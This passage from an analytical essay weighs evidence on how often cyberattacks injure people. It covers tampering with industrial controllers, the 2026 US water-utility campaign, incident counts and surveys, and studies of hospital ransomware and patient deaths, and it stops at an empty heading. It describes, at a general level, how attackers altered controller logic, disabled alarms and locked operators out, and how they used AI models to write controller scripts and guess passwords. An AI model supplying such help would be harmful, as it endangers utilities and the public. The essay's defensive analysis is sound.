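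At one American site, the attackers copied the controller's program, altered it and loaded it back. The altered program still ran the downstream equipment but included new code that overrode the limits on safe operation. The agencies also found changes that disabled shutdowns and alarms, so systems could enter unsafe conditions without warning to operators. The attackers used the manufacturers' own programming software, so their traffic could look like an engineer's ordinary work.

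This resembles Triton in its aim but needed much less skill. The Triton attackers had to understand a specialised safety controller. In the American cases, the shutdown logic was part of the program in an ordinary controller that the attackers could reach over the internet. A site with a separate safety system or a mechanical relief valve would still have had that protection.

The agencies report disrupted operations and financial losses, but no injuries. They do not say which process was involved at the site with the altered limits or what prevented an accident. The process may not have reached a dangerous state before somebody noticed. The agencies mainly advise taking controllers off the open internet and, on Rockwell models, turning the physical mode switch to "run", and the same kind of switch would have stopped Triton nine years earlier.

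### An attack that may not have happened

In February 2021 the sheriff of Pinellas County, Florida, announced that a hacker had tried to poison the water in the town of Oldsmar. An operator at the treatment plant had seen the mouse pointer move across the screen and raise the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that reduces acidity, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The operator immediately changed it back. Officials said the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and that other checks would have caught the change before then.

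In 2023, after the case had become a standard example of how hackers could kill people, Oldsmar's former city manager called it a "non-event" and said that an employee had probably made the change by mistake. The FBI said it had been unable to confirm that a targeted intrusion from outside had caused the change.

The protection layers at Oldsmar would have been equally useful whether an attacker or an employee moved the mouse, but the incident is evidence for security measures only if it was an attacker. If it was an employee, a stronger password would have prevented nothing, and everyone who cited Oldsmar as an attack counted an ordinary error as evidence for such measures.

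People also mistake attacks for malfunctions. Engineers at Maroochy first blamed the installation, and engineers at the refinery blamed a mechanical fault. They discovered the tampering only because the attackers came back. If a single act of tampering had caused an explosion and destroyed the controller, investigators might well have recorded it as an accident.

### Why so few people were hurt

None of these attacks is confirmed to have injured anyone, although several damaged equipment or property. One explanation is that a layer of protection the attacker could not reach usually worked. The table lists the cases where it is reasonably clear what limited the harm.

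| Case | What limited the harm | Could the attackers have overcome it remotely? |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Gradual wear instead of sudden destruction, which Langner thought was deliberate | Yes, by choosing a more violent attack |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Crews who closed breakers by hand | No |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Manual switching, and errors in the code aimed at the relays | Not the switching, but better code might have disabled the relays |
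| Triton | A consistency check in the safety controllers | Yes, with better code |
| Bremanger dam | A riverbed with plenty of spare capacity | No |
| Polish heating plant | Security software | Possibly |
| French blood service | Separate monitoring, and staff who responded | Apparently not |

The explanation fits Ukraine, the dam and the blood service, about half of these cases. Manual operation also appears to have limited the July 2026 attacks on American water utilities, according to the security company LevelBlue. In the refinery and relay attacks, though, people were safe because the attackers made mistakes that better attackers may not make.

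In Maroochy, Lviv and the supermarkets, no layer of protection prevented the damage. Apart from the freezers that caught fire, the damage was still unlikely to injure anyone, because sewage in a creek, a cold radiator or a warm freezer seldom hurts people quickly.

A rival explanation is that most attackers did not want to injure anyone. Boden had a grievance against the council. Langner argued that Stuxnet's makers could have wrecked far more centrifuges at once but preferred to wear them out slowly and stay hidden. Norway's security service thought the intruders at the dam wanted to spread fear and show what they could do. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers target French blood service fridges following supermarket attacks* reports that hackers aligned with Russia said their refrigeration attacks were only meant to expose bad security. That claim is self-serving, since they had tampered with a blood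 bank, and it is hard to reconcile with a temperature setting of 110 °C.

Both explanations predict few injuries, so the low number doesn't show which is right. Cases in which attackers interfered with a safety or protection system are more informative, because those attackers had at least accepted a risk to people or equipment. The four such cases here are Natanz, the refinery, the Kyiv relays and the American site with the altered limits, and none led to a reported injury. But even if each were an independent trial with the same chance of injury, no injuries in four cases would be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with any chance up to about 53 per cent. Four cases are far too few to show that protection layers reliably stop an attacker who is willing to hurt people.

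I think attackers' intent is only part of the answer, because people can also get hurt when nobody intends it. Whoever raised the defrost settings may have wanted only to spoil food, but still started at least 15 fires. Intentions can also change quickly, for example when a war begins, so an owner who relies on attackers' restraint can't know when it will end. A relief valve or a thermal cut-out works the same way whatever the attacker wants.

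Case reports are also weak evidence about the security measures they recommend. Even if a password or switch would have blocked the route used in a particular attack, determined intruders might have found another way in, as Stuxnet's makers did at a plant with no internet connection. The reports also seldom cover plants where a good password kept intruders out, or plants with a bad password that nobody attacked. Without those cases, an investigator can trace how one attack reached the equipment but can't calculate how much a measure lowers the chance of harm.

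## How often attacks hurt people: counts, surveys and the 2026 water attacks

On 26 and 27 July 2026, intruders attacked more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota (Vicens, *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’ at more than 30 local water*, 2026). Michigan then reported attacks on nine of its systems (AP, *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks on its water*, 2026). Because the attackers used much the same method on many similar sites within a few days, the campaign gives some idea of how often such an attack does damage, which a single case can't show.

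CISA later said that attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector that month, which was the first federal count, according to Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026). Some headlines reported this as 100 water utilities, although "systems" could also mean pieces of equipment. The true number is probably higher. McLaughlin (2026), in *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds*, puts it at hundreds of American treatment facilities and thousands of industrial devices in more than two dozen countries. Investigators suspected groups linked to Iran, according to Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water*.

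Utilities often connect a controller to a mobile-phone modem so that staff can reach a remote pump without driving there. A stranger can also reach the controller if the modem is unprotected. In a bulletin on 30 July, CISA (2026) warned even well-run utilities to check for these modems, because contractors and suppliers sometimes install them without documenting them.

The intruders set new passwords on the controllers and changed their network addresses. A controller with a new address can keep running its own program, but other equipment can no longer reach it. Suppose a sensor in a water tower reports the level to a pump several miles away. If the message does not arrive, the pump may not start when the tower runs low, which causes pressure to drop, or may not stop when the tower is full, which floods the site. Utilities reported both pressure loss and flooding to the FBI, and lost messages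 probably caused at least some of it.

### Why some towns lost pressure and others did not

The damage depended partly on whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could run the site by hand. In their notice of 30 July, the FBI and EPA add two other factors, what the equipment did and the model of controller.

Losing a controller that only records a tank's level is an inconvenience, while losing the one that starts the town's main pump is urgent. Even then, a full water tower gives the utility some time. The tower works as a protection layer because an attacker can't empty it faster than the pipes and customer demand allow. Staff also prevented major risks to public health by quickly isolating the affected systems, according to ASIS's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*.

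Some utilities had to stay in manual operation for a long time, and some issued boil-water notices. Low pressure can let groundwater into the pipes, so a utility tells people to boil their water until tests show that it is clean, even if no one has found germs in it. The notice protects people who hear about it and follow it.

At least one organisation also found that someone had altered the program files of controllers at several sites. This is more worrying than a changed password, which staff notice as soon as they try to log in. An altered program may run normally for months before it does anything dangerous.

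### Did the water make anyone ill?

At the end of July, officials reported no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe, according to *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* (Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, 2026). A month later, *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reported still no confirmed widespread contamination.

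These reports make a large outbreak unlikely, but a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. The average American has very roughly 0.6 stomach upsets a year, so a town of 2,000 people would have about 46 in any two weeks without an attack, and that number would vary by about seven by chance. Ten extra cases would be hard to distinguish from this normal variation, especially since most people with an upset stomach never see a doctor.

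If 100 attacks were independent, each with the same chance of injuring someone, and none did, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on that chance would be about 3 per cent. That is much lower than the 53 per cent limit from the four attacks on safety and protection systems described earlier. But the attacks weren't independent. The same people probably carried out many of them, and they mostly locked operators out instead of trying to poison anyone. The limit therefore applies to this kind of attack and is of little use for estimating the risk from one designed to injure.

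The campaign also gives a rough intrusion rate, which was the hardest number to estimate in the risk calculation for the pressurised vessel. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If attackers get into 100 of them a year, the average utility can expect an intrusion once in 500 years. For the invented plant in that calculation, isolation that doubled missed alarms was worth having only if intruders got in more often than once in 89 years, so an average utility with the same risks would be better off without it. However, the attackers targeted controllers that anyone could find on the internet. If 2,000 utilities had such controllers (also an invented figure) and all 100 intrusions happened there, each could expect an intrusion every 20 years and would be better off with isolation.

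### Counting attacks with physical consequences

The most transparent yearly count comes from Waterfall, which sells security equipment to industry, and ICS STRIVE, a public list of incidents. The *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) recorded 57 attacks with physical consequences worldwide in 2025, down from 76 in 2024.

They include an attack only if it was deliberate, became public and had a physical effect, such as lost production, damaged equipment, pollution or injury. The team must also be highly confident that the attack happened. They cover factories, building controls, transport and industrial infrastructure, but not hospitals, telephone networks or shops. The refrigeration attacks on French supermarkets might therefore not count, although they started fires.

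An attack that touches only office computers counts if it stops physical work. Historically, attackers directly compromised industrial controls in only about 30 per cent of the incidents. In another 30 per cent, the owner shut the plant down as a precaution, and in a further 30 per cent, the plant needed an office computer that no longer worked. The remaining 10 per cent came from trouble at a supplier or customer. A precautionary shutdown costs the business money, but it may well make the plant safer while it lasts.

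Counting borderline cases requires judgement. Ginter and colleagues left out the December 2025 attack on Polish wind and solar farms because the power stayed on, even though the attackers ruined control devices and equipment damage is one of the listed consequences. They included an American military operation that stopped Iran from launching anti-aircraft missiles during a bombing raid. They also included a container ship that ran aground in the Red Sea because someone jammed its satellite navigation, which better passwords on the ship would not have prevented.

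The industrial security specialist Dale Peterson likes this report because it lists every incident, so readers can check the totals. Peterson (2026), *number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, uses the list to criticise the report's headlines. Waterfall announced that attacks by states and hacktivists (politically motivated hackers) had doubled. The count rose from 7 to 14, while attacks by states alone fell from 6 to 3. If attacks arrive at random at a constant rate, two successive years will differ by at least as much as 7 and 14 about one time in five. The fall from 76 incidents to 57 is not much stronger evidence of a real change, since chance would produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

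A year earlier, Waterfall Security's *The 2025 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2025) led with a 146 per cent rise in affected sites, from 412 in 2023 to 1,015 in 2024. Peterson traced this largely to three incidents, one of which hit 600 sites, about as many as the whole increase.

Waterfall has a commercial interest in alarming its readers, and the report recommends the type of one-way network device the company sells. To their credit, Ginter and colleagues led with the fall in incidents and wrote that "the sky is not falling".

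### What the surveys add

Surveys can capture incidents that companies never announce. The SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training, asked nearly 700 IT and security professionals about the past year. In 2026, 34 per cent of their organisations had at least one incident in their industrial systems, up from 22 per cent in 2025, as Muncaster (2026) reports in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*. The share who said an incident had affected safety rose from 8 to 13 per cent.

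An effect on safety could mean that an alarm stopped working for an hour and nobody was hurt. The comparison between years is also unreliable because the 2025 figure came from about 330 respondents, roughly half as many as in 2026, and the make-up of the sample may have changed. Other answers changed even more. In 2025, about 15 per cent of incidents caused an outage or degraded the engineering systems, while in 2026, 72 per cent of respondents said that incidents had led to downtime. A jump that large in one year is probably due more to the wording of the question or the choice of respondents than to a change in attacks.

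In the survey, only 15 per cent of respondents were sure they could run critical operations by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40 per cent didn't know. A full water tower would give a utility some time to prepare, but a site without storage would need its manual procedures to work straight away.

Claroty's *New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators Say a Cyberattack Has* (2026) reports higher figures from a survey of 2,000 managers. Fifty-eight per cent said an attack had affected their operations in the past year, and 40 per cent named safety incidents and hazards among the effects of operational incidents. Claroty sells protection for cyber-physical systems, and all the respondents influence technology purchases.

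If the 58 per cent is right, about 1,160 organisations in this one survey had an attack that affected operations. Ginter and colleagues found 57 worldwide. The years don't quite match, and the survey covers more kinds of organisation, but a twentyfold gap needs further explanation.

Secrecy explains part of the gap. Ginter, in *Consequential OT Breaches Dropped in 2025*, suspects that companies have begun to disclose only what the law requires because they fear lawsuits if they get a detail wrong. In the 2025 data, 65 per cent of public reports were too vague to show how the attack had affected physical work. But a long factory shutdown is hard to hide, and Ginter and colleagues see no sign of many serious incidents that have stayed secret. They note that the 2025 SANS survey found only about ten outages from all causes, including employees' mistakes. So most of the gap is probably small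 disruptions that managers remember when they fill in a survey but newspapers would not report.

### Four different things to count

The figures also differ because they measure different steps on the way from an intrusion to an injury.

| What is counted | Example | Why it may not track injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Malware blocked | Kaspersky blocked malicious files or web pages on about a fifth of the industrial computers it protected in a typical quarter of 2025 | Nothing reached the equipment |
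| Operations disrupted | Ginter and colleagues: 57 incidents in 2025 | Many were precautionary shutdowns or office failures |
| Equipment or property damaged | At least 15 fires in the French refrigeration attack of October 2026 | Nobody may be nearby |
| People injured | No regular official count seems to exist | Investigators may record an attack as an accident |

These counts can even rise when people are safer, or fall when they are in more danger. A company that installs better antivirus software on more machines will report more blocked malware, though its staff are probably safer. An operator who stops a refinery at the first sign of an intruder adds to the count of disruptions but may prevent an explosion. A manager who keeps the refinery running to avoid bad publicity keeps that count lower but may allow an explosion.

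Kaspersky sells the antivirus software that blocks the malware. Most of this malware is the ordinary kind that would infect any office computer, so blocked malware on a fifth of industrial computers does not mean that a fifth of plants faced attempted sabotage.

### Attacks beside ordinary accidents

Accidents kill far more people in these sectors than attacks are known to have killed. Road crashes killed 40,901 people in the United States in 2023, according to NHTSA, while no death from a remote attack on a car has been confirmed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts roughly 400 fatal work injuries a year in American manufacturing, most of them unrelated to chemicals or pressure. The US Chemical Safety Board found that a single explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 killed 15 workers and injured 180, whereas no known attack on a process plant is confirmed to have killed anyone.

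The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, received about 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps from 2005 to 2009, including injuries and deaths. These reports don't prove that the pump was at fault, and many involve faults that hurt nobody. When the FDA announced a security update for 465,000 implanted pacemakers in 2017, it knew of no patient harmed by an attack using the flaw that the update fixed.

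Attacks have injured people. In 2008 a 14-year-old in Łódź, Poland, used a converted television remote control to switch the points on the city's tramway, derailing four trams and injuring 12 people. Ransomware has also contributed to deaths in hospitals by delaying treatment, a harm that is harder to count.

The total depends heavily on whether it includes one operation. In September 2024 Israel detonated explosives it had hidden in thousands of pagers and radios before they reached Lebanon, killing dozens of people and wounding thousands. This was tampering with hardware through a supplier, but most people would class it as a bombing, because the explosives did the damage and a pager without them can't hurt anyone. Including it puts the toll in the thousands, whereas a single tram accident could exceed the toll of all the other attacks outside hospitals.

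### Is security only a small lever?

Someone who wants to reduce deaths now could reasonably give tamper protection a low priority. If attackers secretly caused 40 of the road deaths in the United States each year, ending every attack would reduce the total by only 0.1 per cent. Spending the same money on safer junctions or better brakes might save more people, without any need to argue about whether the danger exists.

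Security can explain why few people die in attacks on a well-defended refinery, just as relief valves help explain why boiler explosions are rare. In both cases, the rarity of harm is no reason to remove the protection. But many of the water utilities that attackers reached in July had left controllers open to the internet, with weak passwords or forgotten modems, so security can't explain why so few of their customers were hurt before then. The better explanations are that few attackers had targeted these utilities and that water towers, manual valves and water tests limited the damage when attackers did.

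Attackers can quickly become interested in systems they had ignored. Ginter and colleagues recorded seven attacks with physical consequences across oil and gas, water, electricity, metals and mining worldwide in all of 2025. In July 2026, attackers targeted more than 100 systems in the American water sector alone. Not all of those would meet the stricter rules used for the 2025 count, but a forecast based on that count would still have been far too low. Federal agencies did better by using intelligence than they could have with statistics. In April, the EPA (2026) and its partners had warned that Iranian-affiliated hackers were disrupting controllers at water utilities.

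Governments may also be holding back their more sophisticated tools. Ginter and colleagues argue that a state uses the simplest tool that will do the job, because a sophisticated one loses its value once defenders have seen it. If so, publicly known attacks understate what states could do in a war. This is an inference from incentives, and it favours stronger products of the kind Waterfall sells, but it fits Stuxnet, which went undetected for years and did less damage than it could have.

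In NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran* (2026), Michael Crean of the firewall maker SonicWall described the July attacks as somebody running a "proof of concept". The altered program files are consistent with that, but also with the simpler explanation that the attackers wanted attention and used the easiest targets they could find.

### Attackers who use AI

In August 2026, five American agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write attack programs for Siemens S7 controllers, which are common in factories, power plants and water works (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). The attackers search public databases of internet-connected devices for controllers with old software or default passwords. They then use an AI model to help write a script, based on a free programming library, that can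 communicate with the controller. The script looks like an ordinary monitoring tool, but it can read and change the controller's memory and program. The targeted controllers include versions built for safety functions.

The agencies think the attackers are studying their targets and preparing for later disruption. The agencies list injuries and damaged equipment as possible results, but the activity so far has been mainly reconnaissance and testing, as the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs in Critical* also notes. In a separate case in Mexico, attackers used an AI model to find an industrial gateway at a water utility and suggest likely passwords for it, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign*.

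AI reduces the skill and time an attack needs. Someone with an AI model can work through the manuals of an unusual controller, like the one Triton attacked, much faster and can test many versions of a script. This could raise three terms in the formula for isolating a shutdown system: the number of intrusions (*λ*), the intruder's chance of taking control (*g*), and the intruder's chance of disabling the shutdown system (*d*).

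Defenders can use AI too, but Ginter and colleagues expect them to be slower than attackers to let it act by itself. An automatic defence could mistake an engineer's command for an attack and block an emergency shutdown. That risk makes plants rightly reluctant to install one, but it doesn't deter attackers from automating.

Counting injuries would probably reveal a change in this risk too late. Suppose an attack that kills 1,000 people has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. Deaths would average ten a year, but there would be about an 82 per cent chance of no such attack in 20 years. If AI tripled the annual chance to 3 per cent, deaths would average 30 a year, but 20 years without such an attack would still be more likely than not.

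## Hospital ransomware and patient deaths

Hospitals are an exception to this problem. Attacks on them are common, some of their patients die every week even without an attack, and insurers record who died and when. Researchers can therefore look for a rise in deaths without waiting decades for a disaster.

Most of the evidence concerns ransomware, which locks a hospital's files until somebody pays. An attack can harm patients within hours, because people keep arriving with heart attacks, infections and broken hips, and staff need computers to diagnose them.

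### What stops working

When staff lose access to electronic records, they switch to paper and rely on memory for patients' drugs and allergies, according to Rural Health Research Gateway's *Ransomware Attacks on Rural Hospitals*. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies of attacks in 13 countries. In one study, staff who missed an allergy at admission were unlikely to discover it later on the ward. In others, doctors had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory, and spinal surgeons who could not open a scan risked operating at the wrong level of the spine.

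Laboratories may still be able to test blood but have no quick way to send the results. One hospital worker wrote on social media that results for troponin, a protein that indicates a heart attack, were arriving four hours late. Some hospitals also lost their pagers, telephones and electronic door locks. Others turned ambulances away, which causes longer delays in rural areas. Straw and colleagues cite a finding that the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times further from rural hospitals under attack than from urban ones.

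Some work continues even in a total shutdown. *When all computers shut down*, a study of an attack on a teaching hospital, found a sharp drop in operations and emergency visits but no fall in births, heart catheterisations or outpatient visits. Activity rose by 30 per cent when the records and laboratory systems returned, and by 50 per cent when the imaging archive did. Some of that recovery might have happened anyway as staff got used to working on paper.

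About three-quarters of the ransomware attacks on American hospitals from 2016 to 2021 affected patient care, according to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*. Ransomware gangs want this disruption because they can charge more when patients are in danger, whereas intruders in industrial plants may have had little wish to hurt anyone. A professional negotiator told the health policy podcast Tradeoffs (2023) about a clinic that had cancelled 50 chemotherapy and dialysis treatments. The gang asked for $1.5 million, and the clinic paid $435,000 within a weekend. Tradeoffs could not independently confirm the story.

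### Patients in hospital when an attack began

The health economist Hannah Neprash did not assume that ransomware attacks on hospitals kill patients. American hospitals provide a lot of care that does patients little good, so losing some of it might not increase deaths. One earlier study found that heart patients received less intensive treatment while many senior cardiologists were away at conferences, but were no more likely to die.

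In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) linked a database of ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the US public insurance scheme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. They had built the database from government breach reports, news coverage and a security company's records. It listed 374 attacks on American health care providers from 2016 to 2021, of which 74 affected a total of 163 hospitals.

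Patients in hospital when an attack begins are sicker, on average, than those who went home shortly before it, because someone with a minor fracture may leave the next day while someone with blood poisoning stays for weeks. A larger share of them would die even if the computers kept working, so simply comparing the two groups would overstate the number of deaths caused by the attack.

Difference-in-differences deals with this by making the same comparison at hospitals that were not attacked. Neprash and colleagues applied each attack's date to similar hospitals in the same state. At those hospitals, patients who were still there on that date were 2.77 percentage points more likely to die in hospital than patients whose stays had begun and ended in the previous five weeks. At the attacked hospitals, the gap was 3.95 points. The first gap measures how much sicker the remaining patients usually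 are, so subtracting it leaves an estimated attack effect of 1.18 points.

The researchers then adjusted for age, chronic illness, intensive care and other differences between patients. This eliminated almost the whole gap at the unattacked hospitals but raised the estimated effect only slightly, to 1.27 points. The result therefore does not seem to depend on how well insurance claims describe illness, which is reassuring because they describe it crudely. Since 3.74 per cent of all patients in the sample died in hospital, the researchers describe the effect as a 34 per cent increase.

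The method assumes that, without the attack, the gap would have been the same at both groups of hospitals. The groups can differ in other ways, and the attacked hospitals were larger and had slightly higher mortality to begin with. The comparison would be misleading if something else, such as a local wave of COVID-19, raised deaths at the attacked hospitals at the same time. Neprash and colleagues checked whether a hospital's admissions, revenue or death rate in one week predicted an attack in the next, and none did. They also repeated the analysis using hospitals that attackers hit at least five weeks later as the comparison group, and got 1.40 points, or 38 per cent.

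### How firm is the estimate?

The same researchers, listed as McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, had released a working version in 2023. In it, they compared attacked hospitals with all suitable hospitals in the same state outside the local area, instead of a matched selection. The table gives the estimates from both versions, with approximate confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

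| Version and comparison group | Rise in deaths in hospital, percentage points | 95 per cent interval | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working version, same state | 0.77 | −0.05 to 1.59 | 20.7% |
| Working version, attacked later | 1.23 | 0.31 to 2.15 | 36.0% |
| Published version, matched hospitals | 1.27 | 0.41 to 2.13 | 34% |
| Published version, attacked later | 1.40 | 0.52 to 2.28 | 38% |

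All four estimates are in the same direction, but the first was only marginally significant (P = 0.07), and the size depends on the choice of comparison hospitals. Excluding the two largest attacks also weakens the published result slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26 points. An effect looks well supported, but its size is much less certain than "34 to 38 per cent" suggests, because that range reflects only the choice between two comparison groups.

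The choice of baseline death rate also affects the percentages, though not the number of extra deaths. The researchers used the average rate of about 3.7 per cent, but patients still in hospital when an attack began were sicker than average. The unadjusted gap at the unattacked hospitals suggests that roughly 6 per cent of them would have died without an attack. Relative to that rate, 1.27 points is an increase of about a fifth.

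Some patterns in the data fit the idea that losing access to computers caused the deaths. In the published version, the number of patients fell by 17 to 24 per cent in the first week and recovered within three weeks. In the working version, outpatient imaging revenue fell by 44 per cent and ambulance arrivals by 26 per cent, while the number of clinicians at work did not noticeably change. A simple shortage of staff is therefore unlikely to explain the deaths, although working on paper takes up more of clinicians' time.

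McGlave and colleagues also found that deaths in hospital rose more, by 1.28 to 1.87 points, in the 31 attacks where news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care. Among Black patients, the rise across all attacks was about 2.2 points, which is consistent with other research showing that Black patients fare worse when hospitals are under strain. For patients who arrived during the first week of an attack, the rise was about half a point. That figure is harder to interpret because turning ambulances away also changes which patients a hospital admits.

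Straw and colleagues report that the published study estimated a total of 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years, or about one a month. SecureWorld (2024) reports an earlier estimate of 42 to 67. Both ends of the newer range imply that about 5,400 patients were in hospital when attacks began. Applying the confidence interval for the matched comparison to that number gives about 22 to 116 deaths.

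The count leaves out younger patients with other insurance and Medicare patients in private plans, so the true death toll could be higher. The working version includes a reason it could also be lower.

### Deaths within 30 days

McGlave and colleagues found no detectable increase in readmissions or in deaths within 30 days, including deaths after patients left hospital. If an attack had killed patients who would otherwise have recovered, deaths within 30 days should have risen too.

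One possible explanation is that the attacks changed where people died. Discharging a dying patient to a hospice or to their family takes paperwork, as does arranging palliative care. During an attack, a clinician quoted by Straw and colleagues needed six hours to get one patient onto comfort care with morphine. If such delays kept dying patients on the ward a few days longer, more would die in hospital without any increase in total deaths. Another possibility is that the attacks brought some deaths forward by days or weeks. That would still be harm, but these patients would lose far less life than someone who would otherwise have gone home and lived for years.

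The 30-day result is also too imprecise to settle the matter. The same-state comparison estimated a rise of 0.17 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of about 0.8 to a rise of about 1.2. That interval includes both zero and a rise of 0.77 points, the working version's estimate for deaths in hospital, so the result does not rule out an increase of that size.

The published abstract and the mortality tables in the paper's appendix cover only deaths in hospital, so they neither support nor contradict the earlier 30-day finding. Until a larger sample settles the question, it is safer to say that ransomware raises the number of patients who die in hospital than that it killed 70 people.

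### Simpler comparisons in England

The WannaCry ransomware infected more than 80 English hospitals in May 2017. Ghafur and colleagues compared deaths in the week of the attack with the usual level and found no difference. The attack was halted within a day and the hospitals recovered fairly quickly, so their finding is weak evidence about an outage that lasts a month.

By contrast, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, which mainly studied how hospitals share records with family doctors, found that hospitals affected by WannaCry had a mortality index about 7.3 points higher in 2017. If 100 is the average, as is usual for such an index, WannaCry would have had to cause nearly four weeks' worth of extra deaths in a few days, which doctors would have noticed. More likely, the affected hospitals already differed from the others, perhaps because hospitals that are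 short of money neglect both their software and their wards. A difference-in-differences analysis would have removed any such difference that was constant over time.

### The hospitals next door

An ambulance that one hospital turns away has to go to another. On 1 May 2021, ransomware hit four San Diego hospitals that together handled about a quarter of the county's inpatients, causing four weeks of disruption. Christian Dameff and Jeffrey Tully, the physicians behind the simulated emergencies with hacked devices, worked nearby. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (2023), they and their colleagues studied two neighbouring emergency departments whose computers were working normally.

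| Two neighbouring emergency departments | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without seeing a clinician | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a room, minutes | 21 | 31 | 23 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

Confirmed strokes more than doubled, but the time from a patient's arrival to a brain scan stayed at about 19 minutes, so the staff evidently coped with the extra stroke patients once they arrived. That figure does not include any time lost on a longer ambulance journey.

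The study has no comparison group. Daily visits remained well above their earlier level after the attack, so some of the increase probably had another cause, such as people returning to hospitals as the pandemic eased. However, *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (Abouk and Powell, 2024) found the same general pattern across California: emergency visits fell temporarily at attacked hospitals and rose at their neighbours. The American Hospital Association calls this the "ransomware blast radius".

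In a later study of the same attack, *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes*, Pham, Loo and colleagues (2024) examined cardiac arrests at the two neighbouring hospitals. Straw and colleagues cite the study's finding that survival with good brain function fell from 40 per cent to 4.5 per cent during the attack among patients whose hearts had stopped before they reached hospital.

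Those percentages match two survivors out of five patients before the attack and one out of 22 during it. If those were the numbers, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 13, according to an exact statistical test. The finding is plausible, because minutes matter in a cardiac arrest and a crowded county has fewer free ambulances. It justifies studying more attacks, but with so few patients, the size of the fall in survival means very little.

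Neprash and colleagues studied more attacks and found no significant increase in deaths at neighbouring hospitals. The estimated rise was 0.13 points across the surrounding region (interval about −0.2 to 0.4) and 0.03 points at the nearest hospital (interval about −0.9 to 0.9). The data rule out a large rise across the region, but not a moderate one at the nearest hospital.

The two results can both be right. The national study averaged over all attacks, including many that caused little disruption, and over every kind of patient. Suppose one admission in 200 follows a cardiac arrest, and an attack nearby raises those patients' risk of death by 20 points. Overall mortality would rise by only 0.1 points, too little for the study to detect. Its neighbouring-hospital estimates in the published appendix also cover only patients who were already in bed when the attack began, whereas crowding first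 affects people arriving at the door. The working version did examine new arrivals and found no increase among them either, though it would have had the same trouble detecting a small group. (*Data Breach Information, Hospital Financing, and Patient Outcomes*, a 2024 paper about stolen records, likewise found worse outcomes at nearby hospitals.)

### Three deaths and their causes

Statistics can show that some patients died because of ransomware attacks without identifying those patients. Newspapers, prosecutors and courts instead start with an individual patient.

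In September 2020, ransomware shut down the systems of the university hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany. The attackers had apparently meant to hit the university, whose network was connected to the hospital's, according to *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients*. An ambulance carrying a 78-year-old woman with a failing aorta had to go to Wuppertal instead, about 30 kilometres away, which delayed her treatment by about an hour. She died, and many newspapers called hers the first death from ransomware.

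Prosecutors investigated the patient's death as a possible negligent homicide. The attack had delayed her care, but to bring that charge, they needed to show that the delay had caused her death. After an autopsy and a minute-by-minute reconstruction, they concluded that she was so ill that she would probably have died at either hospital, and they dropped that part of the case.

The second case began in July 2019, when a woman gave birth at a hospital in Mobile, Alabama, during an attack that locked its computers for eight days. The umbilical cord had wrapped around the baby's neck. The baby had severe brain damage and died nine months later. The mother alleged in a lawsuit that staff could not see the fetal heart readings on their usual displays, and that the doctor would otherwise have performed a caesarean in time.

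This account is more specific than the one from Düsseldorf because it identifies the missing information and the treatment that would have followed. But the hospital denied wrongdoing, and Straw and colleagues report that the case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the cause. Even if the mother's account is right, the locked computers were only part of the cause. Her lawyers also blamed the hospital for continuing to deliver babies without telling her about the attack.

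In June 2024, ransomware disabled Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several large London hospitals. One of them, King's College Hospital, later confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. Straw and colleagues count this as a confirmed death, along with 170 reported incidents of patient harm. This is the strongest of the three cases because the hospital traced the delay to the attack, but the hospital did not say that the patient would have lived if the result had come on time.

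Even if the national estimate is right, it is hard to prove that an attack killed a particular patient. If 4 to 6 per cent of exposed patients would have died anyway and the attack added 1.27 percentage points, it caused roughly one in six to one in four of the deaths among them. The insurance claims don't show which deaths those were. A court asking whether the attack more likely than not caused a particular death would have to answer no every time, unless the medical records provided further evidence. The lack of proven individual cases is therefore poor evidence that attacks are harmless.

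### What hospital staff can see

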